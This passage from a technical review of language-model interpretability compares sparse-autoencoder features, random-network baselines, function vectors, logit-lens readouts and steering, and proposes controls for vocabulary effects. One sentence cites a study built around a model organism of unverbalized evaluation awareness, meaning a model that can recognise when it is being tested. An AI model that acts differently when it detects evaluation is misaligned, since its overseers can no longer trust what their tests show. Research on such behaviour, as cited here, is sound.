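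The label itself is doubtful. The feature promotes tokens such as "stroke", "chain", "caps" and "binding". Moghadasi and Ghaderi associate these with cryptography, but they look more like the endings of "keystroke", "keychain", "keycaps" and "keybinding". The feature may simply represent the token "key" or "keys" and the word pieces that tend to follow it.

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, estimate that 35–45% of the features in this same family of autoencoders mainly rebuild common single tokens, and that almost 70% rebuild common pairs. In layer 8, 76% of the features responded to at least one token when the model was given that token by itself. The 76% is an upper limit on the share of single-token features, because a feature that responds to an isolated " keys" may also respond to other words in context.

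Their remedy is a lookup table $T$ with one learned vector for every token $t$ in the vocabulary. The autoencoder adds the current token's vector automatically:

$$\hat h=b+T_t+\sum_i f_i d_i.$$

Each entry in the table starts as the hidden vector the model produces for that token on its own, so the features only need to represent what the context adds. With the table, autoencoders for GPT-2 reconstructed the hidden vectors equally well with about 25% fewer active features. The share of features that responded to an isolated token fell below 5%. In layer 16 of Pythia-1.4B, replacing the hidden vectors with their reconstructions raised the model's loss by 5.5% with the table and 8.1% without it.

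The table has an advantage because it supplies an extra vector at every position, which the comparison of active features doesn't count. In GPT-2 it also adds 50,257 vectors to a dictionary of 12,288. Still, each entry can help only at its own token, so the gain shows that the current token accounts for much of the hidden vector even in the middle of the network. Dooms and Wilhelm also report high cosine similarities between the hidden vectors of tokens in context and those of the same tokens alone. Anisotropy could inflate those similarities, but it wouldn't explain why the correct token was often nearly the closest match in the vocabulary.

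Single-token features are a weak basis for claims about what a model has learned, since a lookup table from tokens to features could produce them. They aren't errors, though, because the model needs to represent the current token.

### Features from networks that never learned anything

If features mostly reflect the input tokens, an autoencoder should find similar ones in a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the trained models, on the same models before training, and on versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of a similar size. One randomized version kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector at every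 position, so a token's embedding was different each time it appeared.

To score a feature, one language model call writes an explanation of the text that activates it, and a second call uses that explanation to judge whether the words marked in passages are the ones that activate the feature. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as model size increased.

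The control suggests that this happens because a random network still turns each token into a fairly consistent vector. A feature can therefore respond to " aunt" and score highly with the explanation "the word aunt". Random weights can also preserve sparse structure. If a token's embedding is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of the same number of transformed directions. Heap and colleagues found that passing word vectors through a small random network even made them easier to rebuild from a few features.

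Their other measure did separate the networks. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples, the entropy

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

is 0 for a feature that responds only to " keys" and 3 for one that responds equally to eight tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later features depend more on context. In the random networks it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. High entropy alone doesn't indicate meaning, however, because the control with inconsistent embeddings also had high entropy.

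Other comparisons favour the trained networks more clearly. *SAEBench* (2025) trained autoencoders on trained and random versions of Pythia-1B. The trained model did much better on most tests with labelled concepts, such as finding one feature that identifies a topic, but only slightly better on automatic explanations. The random model did better on one test of removing concepts, but that result may be misleading because the test's classifiers were much less accurate on the random model to begin with.

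Reproducibility may also help distinguish a trained model's features from a random model's. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) fitted autoencoders to a trained GPT-2 and a random one. The random model's features could again earn high explanation scores, but they did not recur when the autoencoder was retrained with a different seed. A feature that does recur isn't necessarily sophisticated, because training pushes any autoencoder to represent the most common tokens.

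These results discredit the explanation score as evidence of learned computation, but not the features. Heap and colleagues say their results don't imply that autoencoders fail to find meaningful features in trained models.

### Random directions inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the autoencoder and left the language model intact in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. An autoencoder's encoder decides when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the feature directions $d_i$. One baseline fixed the decoder's directions at random, and another fixed the encoder's at random. A "soft-frozen" baseline let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

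The autoencoders were trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds the hidden vectors. The editing test swaps features to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
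|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing facts | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

(The rows use different types of autoencoder, with 160 or more active features.)

The soft-frozen version also nearly matched full training on automatic explanations, scoring 0.88 against 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests can't confirm that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

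The closest match, the soft-frozen version, is much less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to the starting one, whereas cosines between random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions have a standard deviation of about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a great deal, and its encoder is unrestricted. The fully frozen versions are better random baselines, and they did clearly worse in the table.

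The frozen decoder did match full training on one test, which looks for a single feature that predicts a property such as a text's topic. Both scored 0.70 with 225 active features. But this test uses only the features' activations, which come from the trained encoder, so random decoder directions need not lower the score. The frozen encoder's score of 0.65 is more surprising, though Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a topic by chance.

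They also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some active far more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequently active. Dooms and Wilhelm found the same bias for tokens, but here it appears in data that contains no words. A dictionary of features may therefore describe the common contents of a model's vectors well and miss most of the rare ones.

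### Features that need context

Some features do more than a token lookup table could. In layer 8 of GPT-2, 24% of the features that Dooms and Wilhelm examined did not respond to any isolated token. A minority also didn't respond to any of 212,000 common sequences of up to six tokens, and these seemed to have more interesting meanings. The researchers also rated the complexity of 20 features from each autoencoder on a five-point scale, without knowing which autoencoder each feature came from. The average complexity rating was 1.7 without the lookup table and 3.0 with it. The sample is small, and they call the ratings preliminary.

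*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) rebuilt the name circuit from sparse features and found groups that correspond to the heads Wang and colleagues had identified. One feature marks a name that follows "and". In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", it is active at " Mary" and helps the name movers attend there. It can't do this if the first two names are swapped, because the correct answer then no longer follows "and". The feature depends on a name's surroundings rather than on which name it is, so no vector stored for " Mary" could replace it. It also shows that the model uses partly different mechanisms for the two name orders, which are combined in the average logit difference.

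### Features that detect and features that write

The "keys" feature shows that the tokens that activate a feature can differ from those it makes the model output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, examined both sets of tokens for 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They applied the final normalization and the unembedding to each feature's direction and kept the 20 highest-scoring tokens. The input score is the fraction of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also on this list.

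For the output score, they greatly amplified the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and looked at the listed token that the model then ranked highest. If its rank is $r$, its probability is $p$ and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, they compute

$$P=\left(1-\frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

and subtract the value of $P$ without the intervention.

Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the network, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero, and in the last third this reversed. A feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B had an input score of 0.82 for variants of "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no useful effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for variants of "hair", and amplifying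 it produced fluent sentences about hair.

Features that score high on both measures often behave like the "primary" feature. One feature with "contact" at the top of its token list made the model write about "lenses". In these cases the token list mainly describes what the feature detects, and the feature's effect on the text comes from what usually follows the detected word.

The distinction is useful for steering. On AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model rates the steered text, Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement from discarding features with low output scores. Their table shows that part of this has another source:

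| Sparse features on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Score published with AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues' rerun, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Selecting features raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31 compared with the paper's own rerun. The selected features cover fewer concepts, which may be the easier ones. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 in the published results.

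Steering toward simple concepts may not require learned features. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared methods on four models by checking whether an edit made the intended concept appear in the text. Edits based on the logit lens, which raise a chosen token's score directly, generally did better than those based on sparse features or linear probes. The test suits logit-lens edits, since a direction defined by a word's output vector should be good at producing that word. The result is weaker evidence about concepts that no single word expresses.

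Both of Arad and colleagues' scores have the same limitation, because they use the unembedding matrix to get the token list. Gemma uses one matrix for input and output, so an early feature that points along a token's embedding will have that token on its list almost by construction. In a model with separate matrices, a feature could detect the same word and still have an input score of zero. The fall in input scores across layers may therefore be partly due to hidden vectors moving away from the input coordinates, and not only to features no longer detecting words.

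Both scores were low in the middle layers. Arad and colleagues suggest that features there play intermediate roles. But a feature that marks a name's position, or changes how the model writes without favouring particular words, would also score low on both, even if it strongly affected the output.

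## Steering directions that vocabulary readouts cannot decode

A steering direction may act just by raising the scores of certain tokens, and projecting it through the unembedding matrix should then show which ones. If it instead acts by changing what later layers compute, the tokens from that projection could look like nonsense even though the steering works.

### Function vectors

Function vectors are a good test because they make a model perform a task, not say a particular word. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave models prompts with ten worked examples, such as words paired with their opposites, and averaged each attention head's output at the last position. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct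 answer rose. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of the average outputs $\bar a^{\,t}$ over the set $\mathcal{A}$ of heads with the largest effects:

$$v_t=\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\bar a^{\,t}.$$

In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, they used the same ten heads for every task. Adding the vector about a third of the way through the network raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% when the prompts contained no examples. They tested only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. With the English–French vector added, GPT-J completed 'The word "daily" means' with "tous les jours".

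A vector could do some of this by raising token scores alone. Suppose that after "France" the model gives a comma a logit of 9, " Paris" 6 and " Tokyo" 2, and after "Japan" the two cities swap scores. A vector that adds 5 to every capital makes " Paris" the top token after "France" and " Tokyo" the top token after "Japan". The ten heads mostly attend to the answers in the examples, so the vector might be little more than an average of those answers.

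If so, it should work just as well near the end of the network. But Todd and colleagues found that its effect fell sharply in late layers, which suggests that later layers have to process it. Part of the fall could come from scale, because hidden vectors usually grow from layer to layer and the final normalization then shrinks the contribution of a vector of fixed length.

Further evidence comes from *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), where function vectors taken from written instructions also improved accuracy on prompts without examples. These vectors can't be averages of example answers. But they mostly involved different attention heads from function vectors taken from examples, so the two kinds may not work in the same way.

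### Rebuilding a vector from its tokens

When Todd and colleagues read the vectors through the unembedding, the country–capital vector gave " Moscow", " Bangkok" and " Paris", and the present–past vector gave past-tense verbs. The English–French vector gave fragments. They then built new vectors to match either the probabilities of the top 100 tokens or those of all 50,000 or so, and tested them on prompts without examples:

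| Task | Original vector | Top 100 tokens matched | All tokens matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalize | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country–capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English–French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present–past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular–plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

For capitals, vectors rebuilt to match the top tokens kept most of the effect, so raising token scores may explain much of that result. For four of the other tasks, the rebuilt vectors did about as badly as using no vector.

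The last column is harder to interpret. GPT-J has far more tokens than dimensions, so an exact match on every probability would normally determine everything about the vector except its length and the mean of its entries. The lower accuracy must come from an inexact match or a wrong length. A small mismatch could matter if the vector relies on directions that barely affect the logits. The experiment shows that a list of top tokens usually isn't enough to rebuild a function vector, but it doesn't show that the full set of logits is also insufficient.

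### Steering and readability in 72 cases

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, compared steering with logit-lens readouts on 12 tasks, including antonyms, plurals, capitals and the first letter of a word. The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. To compute function vectors, Nadaf averaged the hidden vectors from 15 prompts with examples and subtracted the average for the same questions without examples, which is simpler than the method Todd and colleagues used.

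Each task had eight templates, such as "The capital of {X} is". Testing each template's vector on the other seven gives 56 pairs per task and 4,032 in total. The vectors mostly transferred well. In base Llama, accuracy on antonyms was 73.8% with the same template and 74.4% with a different one. The largest loss was for English–Spanish, from 83.3% to 65.6%. The cosine similarity between two templates' vectors barely helped predict transfer, explaining at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variance once the task was known.

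For the main comparison, Nadaf took the best steering accuracy and checked how often the logit lens ranked the correct token in its top ten at its best layer. Each counted as a success above 10%. The table shows the results for the 72 combinations of task and model:

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens misses the answer | 10 | 1 |

One of the largest gaps was for capitals in base Llama, where steering reached 88% accuracy and the lens reached 5.6%. Nadaf concludes that function vectors carry instructions for a computation rather than answers.

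The vectors' token lists seem to support this. Even when steering accuracy exceeded 90%, the top tokens included fragments such as "deo" and "aber". On average, only 0.3–3.5% of the top 50 tokens matched any correct answer to the task. Todd and colleagues, however, had found suitable tokens for most of their tasks. The results may differ because Nadaf's vectors often worked best in early layers, whose coordinates may not match the unembedding. Nadaf's vectors also contain every difference between prompts with and without examples, not just the output of a few selected heads.

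### What the two scores count

The lens scores in the table come from prompts without steering. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own prediction, so if the unsteered model doesn't answer the question, the lens will miss the answer there too. Base Llama named the right capital only 8% of the time without examples, compared with 84% when given five. The result for capitals therefore shows that steering can start a task the model was not performing, but not that the lens misses the answer while the steered model produces it.

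Nadaf also applied the lens after steering and found the capital at most 7.8% of the time at any layer. This is hard to reconcile with 88% accuracy, because if the model is about to write " Paris", that token must rank first at the last layer. The result is therefore weaker evidence for a hidden mechanism than it appears.

The most likely explanation is that the two methods are scored differently. The steering test accepts an answer anywhere in the generated text, which is usually at most five tokens long, whereas the lens test requires one specific first token. A continuation such as " the city of Paris" would pass the steering test but could fail the lens test. The lens test also accepts either " Paris" or "Paris", but not both.

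The same mismatch appears without steering. Instruction-tuned Gemma wrote the correct first letter in 41% of tests, but the lens ranked it in the top ten only 8.1% of the time at its best layer. Some of those matches may be chance, because a single letter can match inside another word.

This weakens Nadaf's further claim that model families respond differently to steering. In instruction-tuned Mistral, steering raised the lens's score for the colours of objects from 1.2% to 91.8%, but it hardly changed the scores for similar gaps in Llama and Gemma. Nadaf suggests that steering writes answers into Mistral's hidden vectors but redirects attention or MLPs in the other two families. Differences in how the three tokenizers split the answers could explain some of this contrast.

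### Why the counts differ

Nadaf reports 14 gaps in the tuned-lens test but 10 elsewhere. The extra four appear to come from a task that reverses the sentiment of a phrase. To score the readout for this task, the main table uses whether the hidden vector leans towards positive or negative words, but the tuned-lens test seems to use the answer's first token. Nadaf lists this task as a gap for instruction-tuned Gemma. Adding one such gap each for base Llama, base Gemma and instruction-tuned Mistral reproduces the reported total for every model.

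The 10% threshold matters more. Applying other thresholds to Nadaf's published scores gives:

| Threshold for both scores | Steerable only | Readable only |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 3 |
| 20% | 20 | 3 |

Nadaf defines success by steering accuracy averaged over the eight templates, but the published counts match the accuracy of the best template. With the averages, 9 cases are steerable but not readable and 8 are readable but not steerable, so the claim that readable tasks can almost always be steered would no longer hold.

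Steering also had more chances to succeed, because Nadaf searched every layer and at least eight strengths and reported the best score on the test prompts. If a vector's true accuracy were 5% at every setting, a single setting would score above 10% on 50 test prompts about 4% of the time, so a search over hundreds of settings could easily find one that did. Some failures could therefore have been counted as "steering works". But this can't explain the ten steerable-only cases, where the best accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%.

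Searching over settings makes a large difference in other models too. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors on 11 tasks across many model families. With default settings, the vectors reached 90% of the accuracy that five examples gave in 20% of model-task combinations. Searching over layers, strengths and numbers of heads raised this to 52%. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that adding function vectors did not get Gemma 3 models to perform tasks without examples.

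### Do trained decoders find the answer?

Nadaf used a restricted version of the tuned lens that only rescales each entry and adds a constant, with no full matrix:

$$T_\ell(h)=(1+\delta_\ell)\odot h+b_\ell.$$

Training minimized the squared distance between the lens's output and the final hidden vector. Thirteen of the 14 gaps remained. This negative result is weaker because the lens cannot move information between entries, although Nadaf argues that the restriction makes it stronger. If a layer stores the answer in entry 1 and the unembedding reads it from entry 2, the lens cannot move it to entry 2.

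Nadaf then trained small two-layer neural networks to predict the answer from unsteered hidden vectors, and tested them on words they had not seen in training. A control network learned from shuffled answers. A gap counted as closed if the correct answer was in the probe's top ten at least 10% of the time and the probe beat the control by at least 5 percentage points. By this standard, the probes closed the first five gaps in the table:

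| Model and task | Steering | Logit lens | Probe | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, capital | 88% | 5.6% | 39.6% | 12.5% |
| Llama base, category | 40% | 2.3% | 44.1% | 18.4% |
| Llama instruct, first letter | 96% | 4.7% | 49.3% | 30.9% |
| Gemma instruct, first letter | 100% | 8.1% | 91.2% | 34.6% |
| Mistral instruct, capital | 54% | 5.6% | 11.8% | 0.7% |
| Llama base, first letter | 46% | 0.0% | 33.1% | 30.9% |
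| Llama base, colour | 48% | 2.4% | 82.4% | 88.2% |
| Gemma instruct, colour | 90% | 5.9% | 88.2% | 93.4% |
| Mistral instruct, colour | 88% | 7.1% | 88.2% | 98.5% |
| Mistral instruct, synonym | 44% | 9.1% | 4.9% | 4.2% |

Most of the other five were not fairly tested, although Nadaf describes them as invisible to every decoder tried. The colour task has only about eight answers, so a probe that always lists the common colours will almost always have the right one in its top ten. The control already scored this well, which left the real probe no room to do better.

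The synonym result has a different problem, because the probe learns each token's output weights from the training answers and can hardly ever produce an answer that was not among them. In Gemma, the probes scored exactly zero on plurals and past tenses, although the logit lens recovered 67–90% of those answers. A probe's failure on synonyms is therefore weak evidence about the hidden vector. Among the five remaining gaps, the probe had a reasonable chance of success only on the first-letter task in base Llama.

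The probe's success on capitals in Llama is odd for the same reason, since each country has its own capital. The probe could succeed if several capitals shared a first token, such as a single letter. If the lens were also scored on those fragments, it could miss a capital that the model was about to write as one whole token. Gemma's results fit this explanation. Its larger vocabulary should split fewer names, and in Gemma the lens found 82–93% of capitals while the probe found none. A list of the scored tokens would show whether the explanation is correct.

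### Readability as a predictor of steering

Jayadev Billa's *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reaches almost the opposite conclusion to Nadaf, namely that the logit lens shows where steering will work. The readability score for a layer is the share of prompts for which the lens ranks the correct token first:

$$A(\ell)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_v\; u_v\cdot\mathrm{Norm}\big(h_\ell^{(i)}\big)=t_i\right].$$

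Here $t_i$ is the correct token for prompt $i$, and the bracket counts as 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise.

To steer geography questions towards "Spanish", Billa averaged the hidden vectors of the 56 prompts with that answer and subtracted the average of the other 508. Adding this direction to the hidden vectors of the other prompts should make the model more likely to output "Spanish", the wrong answer for them. The table compares the best of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers for steering, numbered from 0, with the layer where each lens was most accurate. The percentages give the steering effect at the lens's layer as a share of the effect at the best layer.

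| Task family | Best layer | Logit lens's choice | Tuned lens's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 24 | 24 (100%) | 21 (8%) |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 23 (100%) | 25 (−2%) |
| Sequence | 24 | 24 (100%) | 21 (47%) |
| Word transformation | 23 | 24 (99.7%) | 22 (88%) |
| Geography | 22 | 25 (0.1%) | 22 (100%) |

The logit lens chose better in four of the five families. This evidence is limited because the directions for analogies and word transformations came from only three and four target prompts, respectively. The one failure disappears if the last layer is excluded, as Billa does in another comparison. A correct readout at the last layer should reproduce the model's own prediction, but in a Qwen model the geography score there dropped to 0.2%. Billa attributes this to a normalization mismatch. Applying the final normalization twice could cause such a drop.

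Billa also compared 24 sets of questions with two possible answers, such as Europe or Asia. Peak readability correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that the lens could never read and steering could not affect. Among sets with readability above 10%, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.93 in three models but only about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B. Odd and even numbers were an exception. Their readability reached 26.5%, but steering raised the target's probability by less than one percentage point. The steering direction ranked the target token below more than 13,000 others.

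### Do the two studies conflict?

Billa and Nadaf mostly measure different things. Billa pushes every prompt towards the same token. In late layers, this is close to what the unembedding computes directly, since adding a direction $d$ to the normalized vector changes the target's logit by $u_t\cdot d$, so it is unsurprising that a vocabulary readout predicts the effect. Nadaf adds one vector but needs a different answer for each prompt, which the rest of the network has to supply.

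The layers where steering works differ for a related reason. In patching experiments, Dumas and colleagues found that the output language reached the last position before the concept did. If information about the task generally arrives before the answer, a direction for the task could work early, while a direction for "Paris" would work only once the answer has arrived. When Billa steered prompts about London towards "Paris" in Gemma-2-2B, steering at layer 13 had no effect, but steering at layer 22 changed the text.

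Nadaf's results conflict with Billa's practical rule that steering with a difference of averages will have a negligible effect if readability never reaches 5%. Nadaf's vectors are also differences of averages. For naming a word's category in base Llama, even top-ten readability peaked at 2.3%, yet steering reached 40% with the best template. The rule may hold for steering towards a single token, but it doesn't seem to hold for tasks.

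In both studies, the model's ability without steering could explain part of the results. Nadaf found that unsteered accuracy correlated with steering accuracy at 0.72 to 0.87, and Billa found much higher readability on questions the model answered correctly. A fairer comparison would build both kinds of vector for the same questions in one model and score the readout and the steered output on the same first token.

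### What a failed readout can mean

The simplest possibility is that the answer is absent from the last position. Before a model begins to name a capital, that position may not encode any capital that the lens could decode, even if the model has learned the correct one.

The information may also be present in a form that the unembedding doesn't turn into the right token. In instruction-tuned Gemma, the probe recovered the first letter 91.2% of the time at layer 38 of 42, far more often than the lens did. Such directions can still affect the logits, although Nadaf calls them orthogonal to the unembedding matrix. Because there are many more tokens than dimensions, a full-rank matrix maps every direction to some change in the logits, though the change may be small or spread over thousands of tokens.

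Finally, the vector may contain an instruction rather than an answer. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Todd and colleagues with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They added the function vector for copying the last item to the one for giving the first country's capital, then subtracted the one for copying the first item. The resulting vector made GPT-J give the *last* country's capital 60% of the time, compared with 32% when the model was given ten examples of the task. Both capital tasks have the same possible answers, so promoting capitals in general could not have selected the right country. The same method reached 76% for capitalizing the last word and 41% for naming the company behind the last product, but only 7% for antonyms and 6% for French translations.

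## Controls that separate vocabulary effects from computation

Suppose a researcher applies the logit lens to layer 16 of a 32-layer model and finds words such as " danger", " hazard" and " threat" near the top of the readout whenever a prompt describes a dangerous situation. The researcher concludes that layer 16 represents danger. This example and the numbers in the table are invented. The table gives the share of readouts with at least one of ten chosen words in the top ten.

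| Source of the vectors | Words counted | Share of readouts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous prompts | Danger words | 60% |
| Safe prompts | Danger words | 9% |
| Dangerous prompts | Matched words | 5% |
| Safe prompts | Matched words | 4% |
| Dangerous prompts with their words shuffled | Danger words | 48% |
| Random vectors with matched covariance | Danger words | 3% |
| Words of the dangerous prompts, each processed alone, then averaged | Danger words | 35% |

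### Shifted output vectors and matched words

Adding the same vector to every row of the unembedding matrix doesn't change the model's predictions, so it shouldn't change a finding about the model either. The 60% figure passes this test automatically because the shift doesn't affect the ranking of tokens. An average cosine between the hidden vectors and the rows for danger words might fail, for example by falling from 0.20 to 0.02. A result that passes doesn't depend on an arbitrary offset, but common tokens or tokens with long rows could still dominate the ranking.

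To test for that, the researcher can pair each danger word with a comparison word that has a similar frequency in text, a similar row length after subtracting the mean row, and the same number of tokens. Matching on frequency alone isn't enough, because the relation between frequency and row length differs between models. Token count matters because a readout can score only one token of a multi-token word at a time, and many unrelated words may share that token.

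The safe prompts are also needed because the lens might be biased towards these ten danger words on every input. Subtracting both biases gives (60 − 9) − (5 − 4) = 50 percentage points. This rules out a fixed bias towards the danger words, or towards any words of similar frequency and length, as the main explanation.

A comparison with unrelated words doesn't rule out an effect of similar output vectors, which make related words rise together. Suppose each of ten words reaches the top ten in 2% of readouts. Five or more will appear there together in less than one in a million readouts if the words are independent, but in 2% of readouts if their output vectors are identical. So if the claim is that danger words fill half the list, the comparison words should also share a topic, such as weather, and their output vectors should be about as similar to one another as those of the danger words.

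Researchers should also fix the word list before seeing the results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the Jacobian lens to predict when a model would emit a particular marker. It measured success by AUC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. A readout from Anthropic's work had a median AUC of 0.531 across four benchmarks, while a difference score based on an extended word list reached 0.717. With that much variation, a researcher could make a weak readout look useful by trying several lists and reporting the best.

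### Shuffled prompts and random vectors

Shuffling the words of each dangerous prompt keeps its vocabulary but destroys most of its meaning. If danger words then appeared in only 9% of readouts, as with safe prompts, the prompt's vocabulary alone could not explain the finding. If the figure were 48%, vocabulary might explain most of it. Because shuffled text is an unusual input, even a large fall could partly reflect how the model handles nonsense.

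A cleaner design keeps the text the same and changes the task. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the same passage after one of two questions. When the model was asked when the events took place, "past" was among the top Jacobian-lens tokens at some positions in the passage. When it was asked only to predict the next word, "past" was not among them, although the model still continued in the past tense. The passage's vocabulary can't explain this difference, but the question's vocabulary might, because a question about time could itself put "past" among the top tokens.

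In the same study, "orange" rose to the top of the readout when the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Without such an instruction, target concepts almost never appeared. However, mentioning a concept could have nearly as strong an effect as telling the model to focus on it. Testing the danger claim therefore requires prompts that mention danger without describing any, such as "The word 'danger' has six letters."

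Random vectors test whether the lens would return danger words for almost anything. They should have the same mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ as real hidden vectors from that layer, because anisotropy means that real vectors favour some directions. The researcher can generate them from a vector $\varepsilon$ of independent standard normal numbers:

$$h'=\mu+\Sigma^{1/2}\varepsilon.$$

The 3% in the table shows that the layer's mean and covariance cannot explain most of the 60%. It does not show whether the real vectors reflect the prompt's meaning or only its words.

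A high rate for random vectors would not have refuted the claim, though, because the baseline can contain the structure it is supposed to lack. Suppose the researcher estimates the covariance from the experiment's own prompts, half of them dangerous and half safe, and every dangerous prompt has a value of 3 along a danger direction while every safe one has −3. The values then have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, so about 16% of the random vectors will also reach 3 or more. Estimating $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from general text mostly avoids this problem.

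When the claim concerns a direction rather than a token list, the researcher can build comparison directions from real vectors and unrelated labels. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found that further training rotated the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts by 17° to 35°. Under distillation (training on text written by a stronger model), 38 directions built the same way from labels unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation there isn't by itself evidence of a change in how the models treat safety.

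### Permuted and rotated unembeddings

Someone has to judge that a list of tokens is about danger, and people are good at finding themes in lists. To test these judgments, researchers can shuffle the output vectors among tokens with similar frequencies and vector lengths, then ask raters to look for themes without telling them which lists are real. If raters found a clear theme in, say, 70% of the real lists and 4% of the shuffled ones, that would rule out the possibility that they find a theme in almost any list.

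But permuting the rows also separates related words, so it can't show whether a meaningless direction would produce a coherent list in the real vocabulary. Rotating all the rows together can. If $Q$ is a random rotation and the rows have had their mean subtracted, the new scores are

$$(Qu_v)\cdot z=u_v\cdot(Q^\top z).$$

The rotation preserves every row's length and every cosine between rows, so " danger" and " hazard" remain neighbours. It breaks only the match between the rows and the hidden vectors. If raters still find themes in 25% of lists after the rotation, the unembedding matrix alone can produce that much coherence. The difference between 25% and the original 70% depends on some match between the hidden vectors and the rows, but that match could still come from static associations between words.

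The choice of permutation matters even more for claims about geometry, because shuffled output vectors produced the same right angles as the original vectors in one test of concept hierarchies.

### Static vectors, synonyms and split names

To measure how much of the lens result comes from single words, the researcher can run the model on each word of a dangerous prompt separately, average the resulting layer 16 vectors, and apply the lens to the average. In the invented results this gives 35%, so more than half of the original 60% requires no information about how the words combine. A plain average of single-word vectors can't account for the other 25 percentage points, but a simple combination that weights some words more heavily still could.

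Prompts whose wording doesn't match the situation help to test whether a readout of danger depends on vocabulary. "The ice cracked under the skaters" describes danger without an obviously alarming word, while "How can I kill a Python process?" is harmless but contains one. If the readout indicates danger for the first prompt and not the second, matching on alarming words can't explain the result, although the model may have learned to associate the phrase "ice cracked" with danger.

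Names that span several tokens are useful controls because no single token stands for the whole name. The plant poison "aconitine" is a better test than "tetrodotoxin", which contains "toxin". If danger words appear only after the last token of "aconitine", the model has probably combined the tokens. This would rule out an association with any one token, but the model could still have memorized an association between the full name and words for danger. An absence of danger words would also be hard to interpret, because the model might represent this particular poison clearly but have no single token for it.

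### Changing the vector

None of these comparisons shows that the model uses the information. A researcher can test that by swapping vectors at different layers. Suppose a prompt describes a ferry with a cracked hull and asks whether it should sail. Swapping the "danger" vector for the "safety" vector in layers 12 to 18 changes the answer from "no" to "yes", but swapping "no" for "yes" works only from layer 22 onwards. As with the swaps of intermediate facts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, this difference in layers would be evidence that the danger vector doesn't work only by resembling the vector for "no".

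The result would still not show what the direction represents. It might represent bad news in general, so the researcher should also swap "sad" for "happy" and try random edits of the same size.

The experiment should measure the decision to sail rather than whether the model writes " danger", because a direction that only promotes danger words would pass the second test. Bhalla and colleagues used that kind of test to compare steering methods.

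### Control tasks and selectivity

The researcher might train a probe to detect danger instead of reading a token list. If the probe succeeds, it may have learned the task from its training labels, in which case it would do nearly as well on vectors that don't represent danger.

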